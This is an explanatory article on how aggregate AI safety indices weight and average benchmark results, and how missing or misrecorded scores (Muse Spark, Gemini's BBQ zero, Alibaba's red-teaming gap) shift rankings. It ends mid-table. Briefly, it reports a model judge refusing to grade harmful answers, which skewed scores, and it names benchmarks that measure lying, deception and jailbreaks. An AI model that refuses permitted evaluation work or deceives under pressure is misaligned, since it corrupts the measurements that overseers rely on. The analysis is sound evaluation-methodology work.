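# How missing dimensions distort rankings in aggregate AI safety indices

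## How an AI safety index turns many results into one ranking

An AI safety index ranks AI models, or the companies that develop them, by a single safety score. Like other composite indices, it calculates this score by combining several indicators, usually as a weighted average. An indicator can be a benchmark result, such as the share of dangerous requests a model refuses, or a grade for a company practice, such as how well a firm protects whistleblowers. Indicators that measure the same aspect of safety, such as honesty or resistance to misuse, form a dimension.

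Composite indices predate the current AI industry. Governments and international bodies use them to compare countries on competitiveness, innovation or sustainability, and a 2006 review counted more than 160. The usual guide to building one is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The handbook acknowledges that statisticians disagree about whether to build composites at all. Supporters think a single summary figure captures something real and gets policy makers to pay attention. Opponents would report only the separate indicators, because they consider any set of weights arbitrary. The handbook leaves the dispute open and asks builders to be transparent about each choice. It also warns that a composite can disguise serious failings in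 some dimensions, which is a worrying flaw in a measure of safety.

### From raw results to a score

The OECD sets out ten steps for building an index. The builder defines the concept, selects indicators, fills in missing values and studies how the indicators relate to one another. The builder then puts the indicators on a common scale and chooses weights and a rule for combining the scores. The remaining steps are to test how far the result depends on those choices, trace scores back to the indicators behind them, compare the index with other measures and decide how to present it. A shorter list is enough to follow how a ranking comes about: choosing indicators, putting them on one scale, weighting them, combining them and ranking by the combined score.

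The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* warns that choosing the concept and its indicators may take two thirds of a project's time. It recommends five to seven indicators per dimension, with a minimum of three. The OECD adds that builders should ideally decide what is worth measuring before asking what data exist.

Suppose someone wants to rank three invented models, A, B and C, on four tests:

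- the percentage of dangerous requests that the model refuses
- the percentage of jailbreaks that succeed (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards)
- the percentage of answers in which the model lies under pressure
- its calibration error, meaning how far its stated confidence sits from its actual accuracy, in percentage points

A higher result is better on the first test but worse on the other three, so averaging the raw results would be meaningless. Subtracting each of the last three results from 100 puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is safer. For example, 28% of jailbreaks succeed against Model B, so it scores 72 for resistance.

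| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of dangerous requests | 98 | 75 | 85 |
| Jailbreak resistance | 20 | 72 | 50 |
| Honesty under pressure | 95 | 70 | 60 |
| Calibration | 91 | 75 | 65 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | **76.0** | **73.0** | **65.0** |
| **Geometric mean** | **64.2** | **73.0** | **63.8** |

Another common scale is min-max normalisation, which subtracts the lowest value any model got on an indicator and divides by the range between lowest and highest, so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. With these numbers, it keeps the order of the arithmetic means but widens A's lead over B from 3 points out of 100 to about 33. It also makes each model's score depend on which other models are included, so adding a fourth, very poor model would change the scores of all three existing ones.

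Some notation will be useful from here on. For a given model, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are its scores on the $n$ indicators after conversion to a common scale. The weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the same for every model, none is negative, and they sum to one. The full score is the weighted sum

$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j x_j .$$

Subscripts identify the model. With equal weights of 0.25, $S_A = 76$, $S_B = 73$ and $S_C = 65$, so A ranks first.

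Equal weights are also a choice, and the OECD describes all weights as essentially value judgements. If the builder gives jailbreak resistance a weight of 0.4 and the other three indicators 0.2 each, $S_A$ drops to 64.8 while $S_B$ changes little, to 72.8, and B ranks first. Rankings in real indices also depend on the weights. In the OECD's worked example, an index of technological achievement for 23 countries, South Korea ranks fifth under equal weights and second under weights set by comparing the indicators' importance in pairs. Norway ranks anywhere from fifth to sixteenth, depending on the weighting method.

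### What an average lets a model trade

The weights in a weighted sum determine how much of a gain on one dimension makes up for a loss on another. With equal weights, one extra point of honesty makes up for one lost point of jailbreak resistance, whether a tenth of jailbreaks succeed against the model or nearly all of them do. The OECD calls this full compensability. Model A tops the ranking even though four in five jailbreaks succeed against it, because it does so well on everything else.

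A geometric mean multiplies the scores where the arithmetic mean adds them:

$$G = x_1^{w_1} \times x_2^{w_2} \times \dots \times x_n^{w_n} .$$

With equal weights on four indicators, the geometric mean is the fourth root of their product. A low score reduces a product more than it reduces a sum, so strong dimensions offset weak ones less. The OECD illustrates this with two countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other scoring 6 on all four indicators. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. In the invented table, A falls from first to second, only just ahead of C, while B's overall score hardly changes because its four scores are close.

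With the geometric mean, a one-point improvement also raises the overall score more when it is made on a low score. If the lopsided country raises one of its 1s to a 2, its overall score goes from 2.14 to about 2.5. If the even country raises a 6 to a 7, it gains only about 0.2. This is a reason to prefer the geometric mean for anyone who wants developers to fix their worst problem first.

For safety, the case against full compensability seems fairly strong. A person trying to get weapons advice out of model A needs only one weakness, and A's good calibration does not remove it. Another worry is that plain sums ignore interactions between indicators. The OECD cites laboratory experiments in which several acidifying pollutants together damaged plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. A model that has dangerous virology knowledge and is also easy to jailbreak might be a similar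 case. But the drawback of the geometric mean is that a single zero makes the whole score zero. The AI safety indices described below all use arithmetic averages.

### Indices that average benchmark results

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, is a very simple composite index. It combines five existing benchmarks that cover six kinds of risk: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. HarmBench and AnthropicRedTeam test whether a model gives harmful answers to requests and attacks. SimpleSafetyTests consists of 100 plainly unsafe prompts. XSTest checks both whether a model answers unsafe questions and whether it refuses harmless ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer. BBQ measures social bias through multiple-choice questions. Two language models score the responses on every benchmark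 except BBQ. Each benchmark yields a score between 0 and 1, with higher meaning safer, and the index is the plain mean of the five scores, so every $w_j$ is 0.2.

The first release covered 24 models. The leaderboard has since grown, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page lists responses from 81 of them.

The five benchmarks have equal weights but unequal influence on the ranking. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reproduces the scores of six companies' models as of November 2025. On four of the benchmarks, every model scored between 0.92 and 1.00, while on HarmBench the scores ran from 0.40 to 0.98. Ranking the six on HarmBench alone gives almost the same order as ranking them on the full average; only Google DeepMind and Meta, which are 0.01 apart on HarmBench, swap places. An indicator on which every model does well adds nearly the same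 amount to every score, whatever its weight. The spread of scores on each indicator is therefore worth checking alongside the official weights. These differences in spread also make a missing result matter much more on some indicators than on others.

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, runs a dashboard with a similar design. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains, its Risk Index averages six tests and ranks models on a scale from 0 to 100, where *lower* is safer. The tests are:

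- **Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set:** how often a model helps with expert virology questions that it ought to refuse
- **Agent Red Teaming:** how easily attackers can make an AI agent misbehave
- **Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration:** how overconfident a model is on hard academic questions
- **MASK:** how readily a model lies under pressure
- **Machiavelli:** how much it deceives in text-based games
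- **TextQuests Harm:** how often it takes wantonly harmful actions in text adventures

The center runs the tests itself, so it compares models on the same questions under the same conditions. The Risk Index is the weighted sum from above with every weight set to one sixth. The calculation differs from HELM Safety's only in direction, since a good Risk Index score is close to 0 and a good HELM Safety score is close to 1.

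### Indices that grade companies

Benchmarks are little help in judging what a company would do if a model turned out to be dangerous, or whether its staff could warn anyone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to cover that as well. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The index's Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six dimensions, which it calls domains. The domains are risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). HELM Safety and the Center for AI Safety dashboard are two of the indicators under current harms, so one composite index can be part of another.

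The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and from a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then reviewed it. Each expert gave every company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise, on the American scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

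| Company | Overall score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C or C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

OpenAI has two grades because the institute printed C in its scorecard and C+ in its text. Z.ai ranks fifth by one hundredth of a point.

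The indicators within a domain had no fixed weights, so reviewers emphasised whatever they thought most important. In the current harms domain, for example, the published averages for xAI and Google DeepMind are identical on three of the four benchmark indicators, and xAI does better on the fourth. Yet xAI got an F for the domain and Google DeepMind got a C. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to generate sexual images of minors on a mass scale, and they could give that more weight than any benchmark. If the weights had been fixed in advance, the grades might well not have reflected those reports.

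Outsiders cannot check the sum because the $x_j$ are pages of evidence rather than numbers, each reviewer has private $w_j$, and the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute acknowledges a tension between expert discretion and consistency across reviewers and domains.

The top level, by contrast, has fixed weights, with each of the six domains counting for one sixth of the overall score. An indicator therefore counts for about 4.2% of the overall score on average in a domain with four indicators, and about 1.7% in the domain with ten. Averaging all 37 indicators directly would instead have given the domains unequal weights, with information sharing counting two and a half times as much as existential safety.

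Six of the nine companies received an F for existential safety. With a geometric mean, any of them that got an F from every reviewer in that domain would have had an overall score of zero, however well it did elsewhere.

### A value for every component

All of these methods need every $x_j$. The sum $S$ has no value if any term is missing, so the OECD puts missing data third in its ten steps, before scaling and weighting, and expects the builder to have a complete data set by the end of that step. AI safety indices rarely start with complete data. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers of leading models were using only 12 as of March 2024. In the Summer 2026 edition, Meta's model Muse Spark has no result on any of the four benchmark indicators, and Alibaba Cloud's model has none on one of the six dashboard tests. In the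 previous edition, the models of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no HELM Safety scores. Results can be missing because nobody has run the test or because a developer has not released the result.

When a model is missing a test result, the way an index treats the gap can decide the ranking. Suppose model A's jailbreak score of 20 were missing from the invented table. Averaging A's three remaining scores gives it 94.7, far ahead of B's 73. Counting the missing test as zero gives A 71, which puts it behind B.

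## Recording what is missing and why

Whether 94.7 or 71 is the fairer score for model A depends partly on why its jailbreak result is missing. If the evaluator's server crashed, the result could have been anything. If A's developer ran the test and withheld the result, a low score is the more natural guess. Published tables often mark both cases with the same dash or "N/A", so an index builder should start by listing every gap and the reason for it.

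### Seven reasons for a gap

| Reason | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never run | Nobody has run the test on this model | The evaluator's budget ran out |
| Run but unpublished | Someone has the result and has not released it | A developer mentions a jailbreak test but gives no score |
| No access | An evaluator wanted to run the test but could not use the model | The developer offers the model only inside its own app |
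| Not applicable | The test does not fit the model | A test with harmful images, for a model that reads only text |
| Run failed | The test ran but produced no valid score | The program that marks the answers crashed |
| Value estimated | The cell holds a number that nobody measured on this model | The builder copied the score of an earlier version |
| No indicator exists | Nobody measures this aspect of safety for any model | How well developers protect their models from theft |

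Many gaps have innocent causes. In *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues mention the cost of running tests, private systems, limited computing power and incomplete data. But from outside, a test that nobody ran looks the same as a test whose result somebody is withholding. An index builder who can't tell which happened should record both as possible reasons. "Not applicable" also needs an explanation of which feature of the model rules the test out, because otherwise developers can use the label for any test they would rather avoid.

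Estimated values are easy to lose track of because their cells don't look empty. When Kaiyom and colleagues checked which models already had published results on the five HELM Safety benchmarks, they used separate symbols for a full evaluation, no evaluation, and an outdated one, where only a previous version of the model had a result.

A company's scores in an index can come from different models. In the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the xAI column refers to Grok 4.1 under bug bounties, Grok 4.2 under fine-tuning and Grok 4.3 under the benchmarks. The models without HELM Safety scores in the previous edition were Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3-Max. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) covers a different test, which measures how often models refuse requests that break regulations or company policies. It gave the two companies 0.55 and 0.79,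 but those scores belong to GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3 235B. Using another model's score may be tolerable in a ranking of companies, but in a ranking of models, 0.55 is at best an estimate for GLM-4.6 and should be labelled as one.

Sometimes an index's rules assign a value when a company discloses nothing. If a company doesn't say whether outsiders can fine-tune its frontier model or download its parameters, the Future of Life Institute assumes that they can't, which is the favorable answer on an indicator about protecting safeguards. If a company publishes nothing about bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, its entry is "No public bug bounty program identified", and reviewers would probably hold that against it. Both defaults may be sensible, but the first pushes a company's grade up and the second pushes it down.

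A real measurement can also be unusable if its test conditions differ too much from those used for the other models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no multidimensional safety protocol that evaluators apply consistently to the leading models. Organisations differ in the attacks they assume, the number of attempts they allow and the judge that scores the answers. The inventory should therefore record the model version, date, source and test conditions for every cell, including those that contain a score.

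### Whether the gap depends on the score

The reason a score is missing can be evidence about its value. Statisticians still classify missing data using a scheme that goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Let $x_{\text{obs}}$ be everything the builder has observed about the models, $x_{\text{mis}}$ the missing scores, and $R$ the pattern of full and empty cells.

Scores are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap has nothing to do with any of the data:

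$$P(R \mid x_{\text{obs}}, x_{\text{mis}}) = P(R).$$

Kaiyom and colleagues found something close to this when they tested language models as judges. In one trial, Llama 3.1 405B failed to score about 0.2% of the answers, always because its output was badly formatted. These formatting errors probably had little to do with how harmful the answers were.

Scores are missing at random, a rather confusing name, if the chance of a gap depends only on things the builder can see:

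$$P(R \mid x_{\text{obs}}, x_{\text{mis}}) = P(R \mid x_{\text{obs}}).$$

Stanford CRFM stopped adding evaluations to the HELM leaderboards on June 1, 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. A model released that autumn has no score there whether it is safe or not, and the index's builder knows its release date. These scores are missing at random as long as, among models of the same age, those without a score are no more dangerous than those with one.

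Scores are missing not at random if the chance of a gap still depends on $x_{\text{mis}}$ after accounting for everything observed. A developer can cause such gaps by withholding bad results, but they can also arise unintentionally. In the same trial of judges, Kaiyom and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the HarmBench answers of DBRX-Instruct, a model that did very badly on that benchmark. Claude graded only 72.8% of them and often refused to grade the harmful ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, half of them harmful, and the judge skips 27 of the harmful ones. The model's safety score is then 50 out of 73, or 68%, instead of 50%. A model with fewer harmful answers would gain less from the same judge. Kaiyom and colleagues chose GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as judges instead.

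A statistical test on the recorded scores can't tell the builder why the others are missing. Suppose six of ten models have jailbreak scores, which average 80. The other four might also average 80 but have gone untested because nobody had the money, or they might average 30 and be missing because their developers hid the results. The builder would see the same table in both cases.

The data can sometimes rule out the most harmless mechanism, in which scores are missing completely at random. If the four models without jailbreak scores average 20 points lower on honesty than the other six, the gaps probably didn't arise that way. But the table can't show whether honesty alone explains the gaps or the missing jailbreak scores themselves also play a part.

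In the Summer 2026 index, five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and those five had the highest overall scores. If the four that did not answer had been chosen at random, they would be the bottom four only once in 126 times. Companies with weak safety practices may have had little to report, or failing to answer may have lowered their grades, since reviewers use the answers as evidence and taking part is one of the 37 indicators. The institute concedes that it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

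Evidence about why scores are missing has to come from outside the table, for example from asking evaluators what happened or testing some of the models whose scores are missing. The main use of the reason codes is to record this evidence. "Run failed because the judge refused to mark harmful answers" suggests that the score is missing not at random, meaning that its absence is related to what the score would have been, while "run failed because of a power cut" doesn't.

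### How common gaps are

Gaps are very common where an index relies on what developers choose to report. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has a table of seven leading models and nine benchmarks for safety and responsible AI. Developers had reported results in only 5 of the 63 cells, compared with 36 of 63 for the same models on nine benchmarks of general capability. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the safety and responsibility benchmarks.

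Stanford HAI adds that the companies do test for safety internally but rarely disclose results on benchmarks that outsiders can compare. Most of the 58 empty cells may therefore represent either tests that were never run or tests whose results were not published. An index that accepts third-party results might be able to fill some of them. For example, Stanford's HELM team has run BBQ and HarmBench, which are both in the table, on dozens of models.

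The AI Agent Index is a much larger table, with 45 fields for each of 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as browsing or shopping for a user. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that the researchers found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 fields, or about 15%. The gaps are concentrated in the fields that a safety index would need most. Information is missing for 64% of the safety-related fields for browser agents, 63% for business agents and 43% for chat agents. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclose no internal safety results, and 23 agents have no data from third-party testing.

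Some developers publish safety results for the language model underneath an agent. Leon Staufer, who led the update, argues that these results are not enough, because behavior that matters for safety also comes from the agent's planning, tools and memory. An index builder who copies the model's score into the agent's row should mark it as an estimate.

The benchmark sheets of the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index are more complete because outside groups ran the tests. The four suites break down into 21 tests or categories, which makes 189 cells for nine companies. Only 22 of these (about 12%) are empty, 21 for Meta and one for Alibaba Cloud.

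These percentages are not directly comparable because Stanford HAI counted results that developers report, the Cambridge-led team counted public information of any kind, and the third count mostly covers tests by outsiders. An index should publish its own count, broken down by dimension and by developer, since an overall figure would hide how the browser agents and Meta differ from the rest.

More gaps are likely as benchmarks age. Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* and found that 137 had stale code repositories. No one has committed to running old benchmarks on new models, though someone still may.

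### Muse Spark's missing benchmarks

The four suites without a result for Muse Spark are HELM Safety, HELM AIR, the Center for AI Safety dashboard and TrustLLM, which scores truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness. Stanford runs both HELM suites and two other groups run the rest, so a common cause seems more likely than four coincidences.

The Future of Life Institute gives no reason for Muse Spark's missing results, and its entry, "Not available", could mean that either the results or the model were unavailable. In the previous edition, from November 2025, Meta's entry was Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download and which scored 0.91 on HELM Safety. Meta has not released Muse Spark's parameters, so the evaluators may have lacked access. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are also closed and have results on all four suites.

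An accurate inventory entry would be "no access or never run; unpublished results possible", with the date. "Withheld" would go beyond the evidence, because Meta answered the institute's survey and so was not refusing all scrutiny. The builder could ask the three groups whether they had tried to run the missing evaluations. The two HELM gaps will probably remain, because the institute took its HELM figures on May 31, one day before the leaderboards stopped adding evaluations. The missing results make Meta's fourth place less certain than it looks.

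### A zero that may be a gap

Gaps can also hide behind ordinary numbers. In the Summer 2026 index, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro has these results on HELM Safety:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.87 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.93 |
| BBQ | 0.00 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 0.94 |
| XSTest | 0.75 |
| **Printed average** | **0.87** |

The mean of all five scores is 0.698, well below the printed average of 0.87. Without BBQ, the mean is 0.8725, which rounds to the printed figure. For the other seven companies with results, the printed average matches the mean of all five tests to within rounding.

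The zero is hard to believe as a measurement of bias. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BBQ* lists 999 questions in HELM's version of the benchmark. Each has three answer options, so blind guessing would get about a third of them right. The previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.96 in November 2025.

One explanation is that the run failed and someone left it out of the average. HELM scores BBQ by exact match, so a model gets no credit for answers that are missing or in the wrong format. Stanford CRFM's *Releases* mentions improved handling of "Gemini content blocking" in an early version of the software. Google's filters had evidently caused trouble before, but this doesn't show that they did here.

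A misprint in the BBQ score could also explain the reported mean. If the score were really 0.86, the mean of all five scores would be exactly 0.87, and any BBQ score from about 0.84 to 0.88 would give a mean that rounds to 0.87.

A third possibility is that the average is wrong. On HELM AIR, Gemini's four category scores run from 0.81 to 0.85, yet its printed average is 0.77, and an average can't be lower than all the scores in it. xAI has the same averages as Gemini on both HELM AIR (0.77) and HELM Safety (0.87), and xAI's are consistent with its own scores. Someone may have copied xAI's averages into Google's column.

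With a score of 0.87, Gemini ties with Grok for fourth place among the eight models. If HELM recorded and counted the zero, Gemini scores about 0.70 and comes seventh. The printed figures are not enough to tell which is correct. Gemini's entry on the HELM leaderboard would show whether 0.00 is a misprint, and the individual responses would show whether a zero came from wrong answers or a failed run. Until someone checks these, the cell should be marked as unverified instead of zero.

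Mistral's model has a similar but less obvious problem. It scored 0.14 on BBQ, also far below chance, which suggests that many of its answers failed on format as well. Its printed average of 0.67 does include that score, putting it clearly last. Without BBQ, its average would be 0.81, about the same as Z.ai's and DeepSeek's. If a builder drops one model's failed run but counts another's, the ranking partly reflects that choice.

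Using separate codes for missing and incorrect responses keeps missing ones from being counted as wrong. In its release of HELM's BBQ data, Stanford AIMS Lab uses 1 for a correct response, 0 for an incorrect one and a separate "Unobserved" category for responses it doesn't have. Checking for impossible values also takes little work. The builder should recheck the source for any multiple-choice score well below the guessing rate, or any average outside the range of its parts.

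### Dimensions that nobody measures

If no model has a value for some aspect of safety, the index has no column for it. Every model can still have 100% coverage, because coverage counts only the indicators that the index includes. The ranking is valid for those indicators, but it is not a ranking of safety in the sense most readers will assume.

The effect on the order is easy to work out. Suppose the unmeasured dimension deserves a share $v$ of the total weight, and a model would score $u$ on it. The score the builder would want is

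$$S^{*} = (1 - v)\,S + v\,u .$$

Leaving the dimension out amounts to setting $v$ to zero. Model A leads model B by 76 to 73 in the invented table. B would overtake A if

$$v\,(u_B - u_A) > (1 - v)(S_A - S_B).$$

With $v = 0.2$, B needs to be more than 12 points better on the unmeasured dimension. Differences of that size are common in both the invented table and the real ones.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't assess what companies spend on protecting their models' parameters from theft, because they rarely disclose it, and that safety culture is hard to document. It also names harms that its benchmarks do not capture, including AI-associated psychosis, effects on education and the concentration of power. Stanford HAI finds that the standardized data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time does not exist. In Solanke's catalogue, 165 of the 195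 benchmarks are only in English, so an index built from them may provide little evidence of how a model behaves in Hindi or Swahili.

Risks that nobody has thought of yet are even harder to list. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 170 test only for known types of harm with fixed triggers, such as a set list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already anticipate. The other seven go further, but only two of them look for entirely unforeseen behavior.

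These gaps need to be listed next to the ranking because the table has no cell for them. Yu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark state which risks it leaves out and what it assumes about how people will use the model, but they found such statements in only 72 of the 210. An index can inherit gaps from every benchmark it includes, so its builder may have to write much of the list from scratch. The ranking's title can also help. "Resistance to harmful requests in English" is clumsy, but readers are less likely to mistake it for a measure of overall safety.

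## Averaging only what was reported

Averaging model A's three remaining scores, which gave it 94.7, is an example of renormalization. The builder averages only the values that exist, which spreads the missing indicators' weight over the rest. If $O$ is the set of indicators for which a model has values and $W$ is the total weight of those it lacks, its renormalized score is

$$R = \frac{1}{1-W}\sum_{j \in O} w_j x_j .$$

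Model A lacks one of four equally weighted tests, so $W = 0.25$ and each of the other three counts for a third of the score instead of a quarter. The model's coverage, the share of the index's weight for which it has actual values, is $1 - W$, or 75%.

Index builders can renormalize without deciding to, because a spreadsheet's averaging function skips empty cells. In *Step 3 (Part II): Missing data*, training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Domínguez-Torreiro (2019) describes ignoring the gaps as the default option among builders of composite indices.

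### Shadow imputation

Renormalization gives the same score as filling every gap with the average of the model's reported scores and then averaging the complete row. If the builder types 94.7 into A's empty jailbreak cell, the mean of all four scores is still 94.7. Imputation means filling a gap with an estimated value, and Domínguez-Torreiro calls this case "shadow imputation" because it is a treatment of the data even if nobody notices it. The estimate here is far too high, since A's actual jailbreak score was 20.

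If an index averages within dimensions first, the hidden estimate for a missing score comes from that score's own dimension. Saisana, Becker and colleagues (2017), in *COIN Tool (beta version)*, explain that a missing indicator gets the score of its group, or the score one level up if the whole group is empty. Suppose the builder puts refusal and jailbreak resistance in a misuse dimension, puts honesty and calibration in a reliability dimension, and gives each dimension half the weight. With the jailbreak result missing, A's misuse score is its refusal score of 98, and its overall score is 95.5. The refusal test now counts for half the index. Grouping helps when models tend to score similarly on the tests in a dimension, but model A refuses plain requests very well and resists jailbreaks very badly, so its refusal score is a poor estimate of its jailbreak score.

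Domínguez-Torreiro also warns that ignoring gaps might encourage countries not to report bad results. It might encourage AI developers to do the same, because leaving out any result below a model's own average raises the model's score.

### The size of the error

The error from renormalizing has a simple formula. Let $m$ be the weighted average that the model would have scored on the missing indicators:

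$$m = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{j \notin O} w_j x_j .$$

The full score $S$ combines the reported and missing parts in proportion to their weights:

$$S = (1-W)\,R + W\,m .$$

Subtracting this from $R$ gives

$$R - S = W\,(R - m) .$$

The error is the missing weight times the difference between the model's score on the reported part and the score it would have had on the missing part. For model A, that is $0.25 \times (94.7 - 20)$, or about 18.7 points, the difference between 94.7 and its full score of 76.

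The builder knows $W$ and $R$ but not $m$, so the formula can't correct the score, though it can show how wrong the hidden estimate would have to be to change a ranking. If two models are $d$ points apart and only one has gaps, their order holds as long as $W\,|R - m|$ is smaller than $d$. A model with 95% coverage and a 3-point lead would stay ahead unless its missing results were more than 60 points worse than its reported ones. With 75% coverage, that threshold would fall to 12 points.

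Renormalizing a geometric mean also implicitly fills in the missing score, using the geometric mean of the model's reported scores. The resulting error can be much larger than with an arithmetic mean. Model A's geometric mean is 64.2 with the jailbreak score and 94.6 without it, an error of about 30 points, compared with 18.7 for the arithmetic mean. An index builder who chose the geometric mean to make one severe weakness count heavily loses that effect when the score for that weakness is missing.

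### Random gaps and uneven tests

Gaps can distort a model's score even when they are unrelated to its safety. If a model is missing one of $n$ equally weighted tests, and each test is equally likely to be the missing one, the $n$ possible values of $R$ average to exactly $S$. But an index publishes only one of those values, and it can be far from $S$.

The dashboard table in the previous edition of the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute in December 2025, shows how much averaging only the reported scores can distort a ranking. It has scores for eight companies on all six of the Center for AI Safety's tests, so anyone can delete a score and compare the average of the company's remaining scores with its full average. Deleting each of the 48 scores in turn, while leaving the rest of the table alone, changes the affected company's rank in 24 cases. The average error is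 about 4.5 points, which is larger than five of the seven gaps between neighboring companies.

The effect of a missing score on a company's rank depends on which test is missing. Lower scores are better on this dashboard, and the average score ranged from 18.8 on TextQuests Harm to 84.9 on the virology test. Removing a company's TextQuests result never improves its rank, and it lowers the rank of five of the eight companies. Z.ai scored 18.7 on that test, almost exactly the average, yet deleting the score drops the company from sixth place to last. Removing a company's virology result never lowers its rank, and it raises the rank of four companies. Google DeepMind would rise from seventh to fourth without its virology score of 100, which four other companies also received.

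The error formula explains this pattern. Let $D_O$ be the average score of all models on the tests that one model has taken, and $D_M$ their average on the tests it lacks. Suppose that this model is equally far above or below the others on every test, so that its gaps have no connection with its relative performance. Then $R - m = D_O - D_M$, and the error is

$$R - S = W\,(D_O - D_M) .$$

Two equally safe models get the same average only if the tests reported for each are equally hard on average. A model with no result for a hard test gets a better score than an equally safe model that took it, even if the result is missing by accident.

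### Alibaba's missing red-teaming score

The Summer 2026 edition contains a real example. The Future of Life Institute accessed the dashboard results on May 15, 2026 and printed scores for eight companies, but none for Meta's Muse Spark. Alibaba Cloud's entry, a preview version of its Qwen3.6-Max model, has no score for Agent Red Teaming. As before, lower scores are better.

| Company | Agent Red Teaming | Virology refusal | Exam miscalibration | MASK | Machiavelli | TextQuests Harm | Printed average |
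|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44.50 | 42.30 | 28.10 | 17.10 | 56.00 | 20.80 | 34.80 |
| OpenAI | 41.50 | 84.00 | 41.90 | 9.90 | 52.00 | 24.40 | 42.30 |
| xAI | 90.10 | 43.90 | 42.50 | 48.30 | 53.70 | 3.90 | 47.10 |
| Z.ai | 75.80 | 98.40 | 58.50 | 15.80 | 56.60 | 22.00 | 54.50 |
| Alibaba Cloud | N/A | 99.50 | 66.30 | 38.50 | 60.10 | 17.20 | 56.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 68.00 | 99.50 | 50.30 | 53.80 | 55.70 | 18.80 | 57.70 |
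| DeepSeek | 90.90 | 100.00 | 57.10 | 32.60 | 54.60 | 26.20 | 60.20 |
| Mistral | 90.91 | 100.00 | 80.50 | 58.60 | 66.10 | 19.50 | 69.27 |

Alibaba's printed average of 56.32, which puts the company fifth, is the mean of its five available scores, while the other seven averages cover six tests. The table marks the empty cell but doesn't note that Alibaba's average covers fewer tests, so a reader who looks only at the averages would assume that all eight are comparable.

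Agent Red Teaming is one of the harder tests. The seven companies with a score average 71.7 on it, compared with 48.4 on the other five tests. Only OpenAI did better on it than on the rest, by about a point. By the formula for uneven tests, skipping Agent Red Teaming changes an otherwise typical model's score by $(48.4 - 71.7)/6$, or about −3.9 points. That is more than the 3.2 points separating Z.ai in fourth place from Google DeepMind in sixth.

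Renormalization in effect credits Alibaba with 56.32 on Agent Red Teaming, where lower is better. Only OpenAI and Anthropic did better. This score might be right, though Alibaba's earlier Qwen3-Max model scored 87.20. Alibaba leads Google DeepMind by about 1.4 points, so it would lose fifth place if its red-teaming score were above 64.5, as five of the seven measured scores are.

The Center for AI Safety runs the tests, so developers don't choose which scores appear, and nothing here suggests that Alibaba hid a bad result. An inventory of gaps should list the missing score as "never run or run failed; reason unknown". The ranking still benefits Alibaba, because the average leaves out a missing score regardless of why it is missing.

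It's hard to say whether the gap affected Alibaba's grade. The Future of Life Institute lists "stronger-than-expected benchmark performance" among the company's highlights, but Alibaba's HELM Safety average of 0.98, the highest of the eight, could justify that praise by itself.

### Comparing everyone on the same tests

One way to remove the advantage is a common-test comparison, which ranks models only on the indicators for which they all have scores. Here that means leaving out Agent Red Teaming.

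| Company | Printed average | Printed rank | Average on the five shared tests | Rank on the five shared tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.80 | 1 | 32.86 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 42.30 | 2 | 42.44 | 3 |
| xAI | 47.10 | 3 | 38.46 | 2 |
| Z.ai | 54.50 | 4 | 50.26 | 4 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 56.32 | 5 | 56.32 | 7 |
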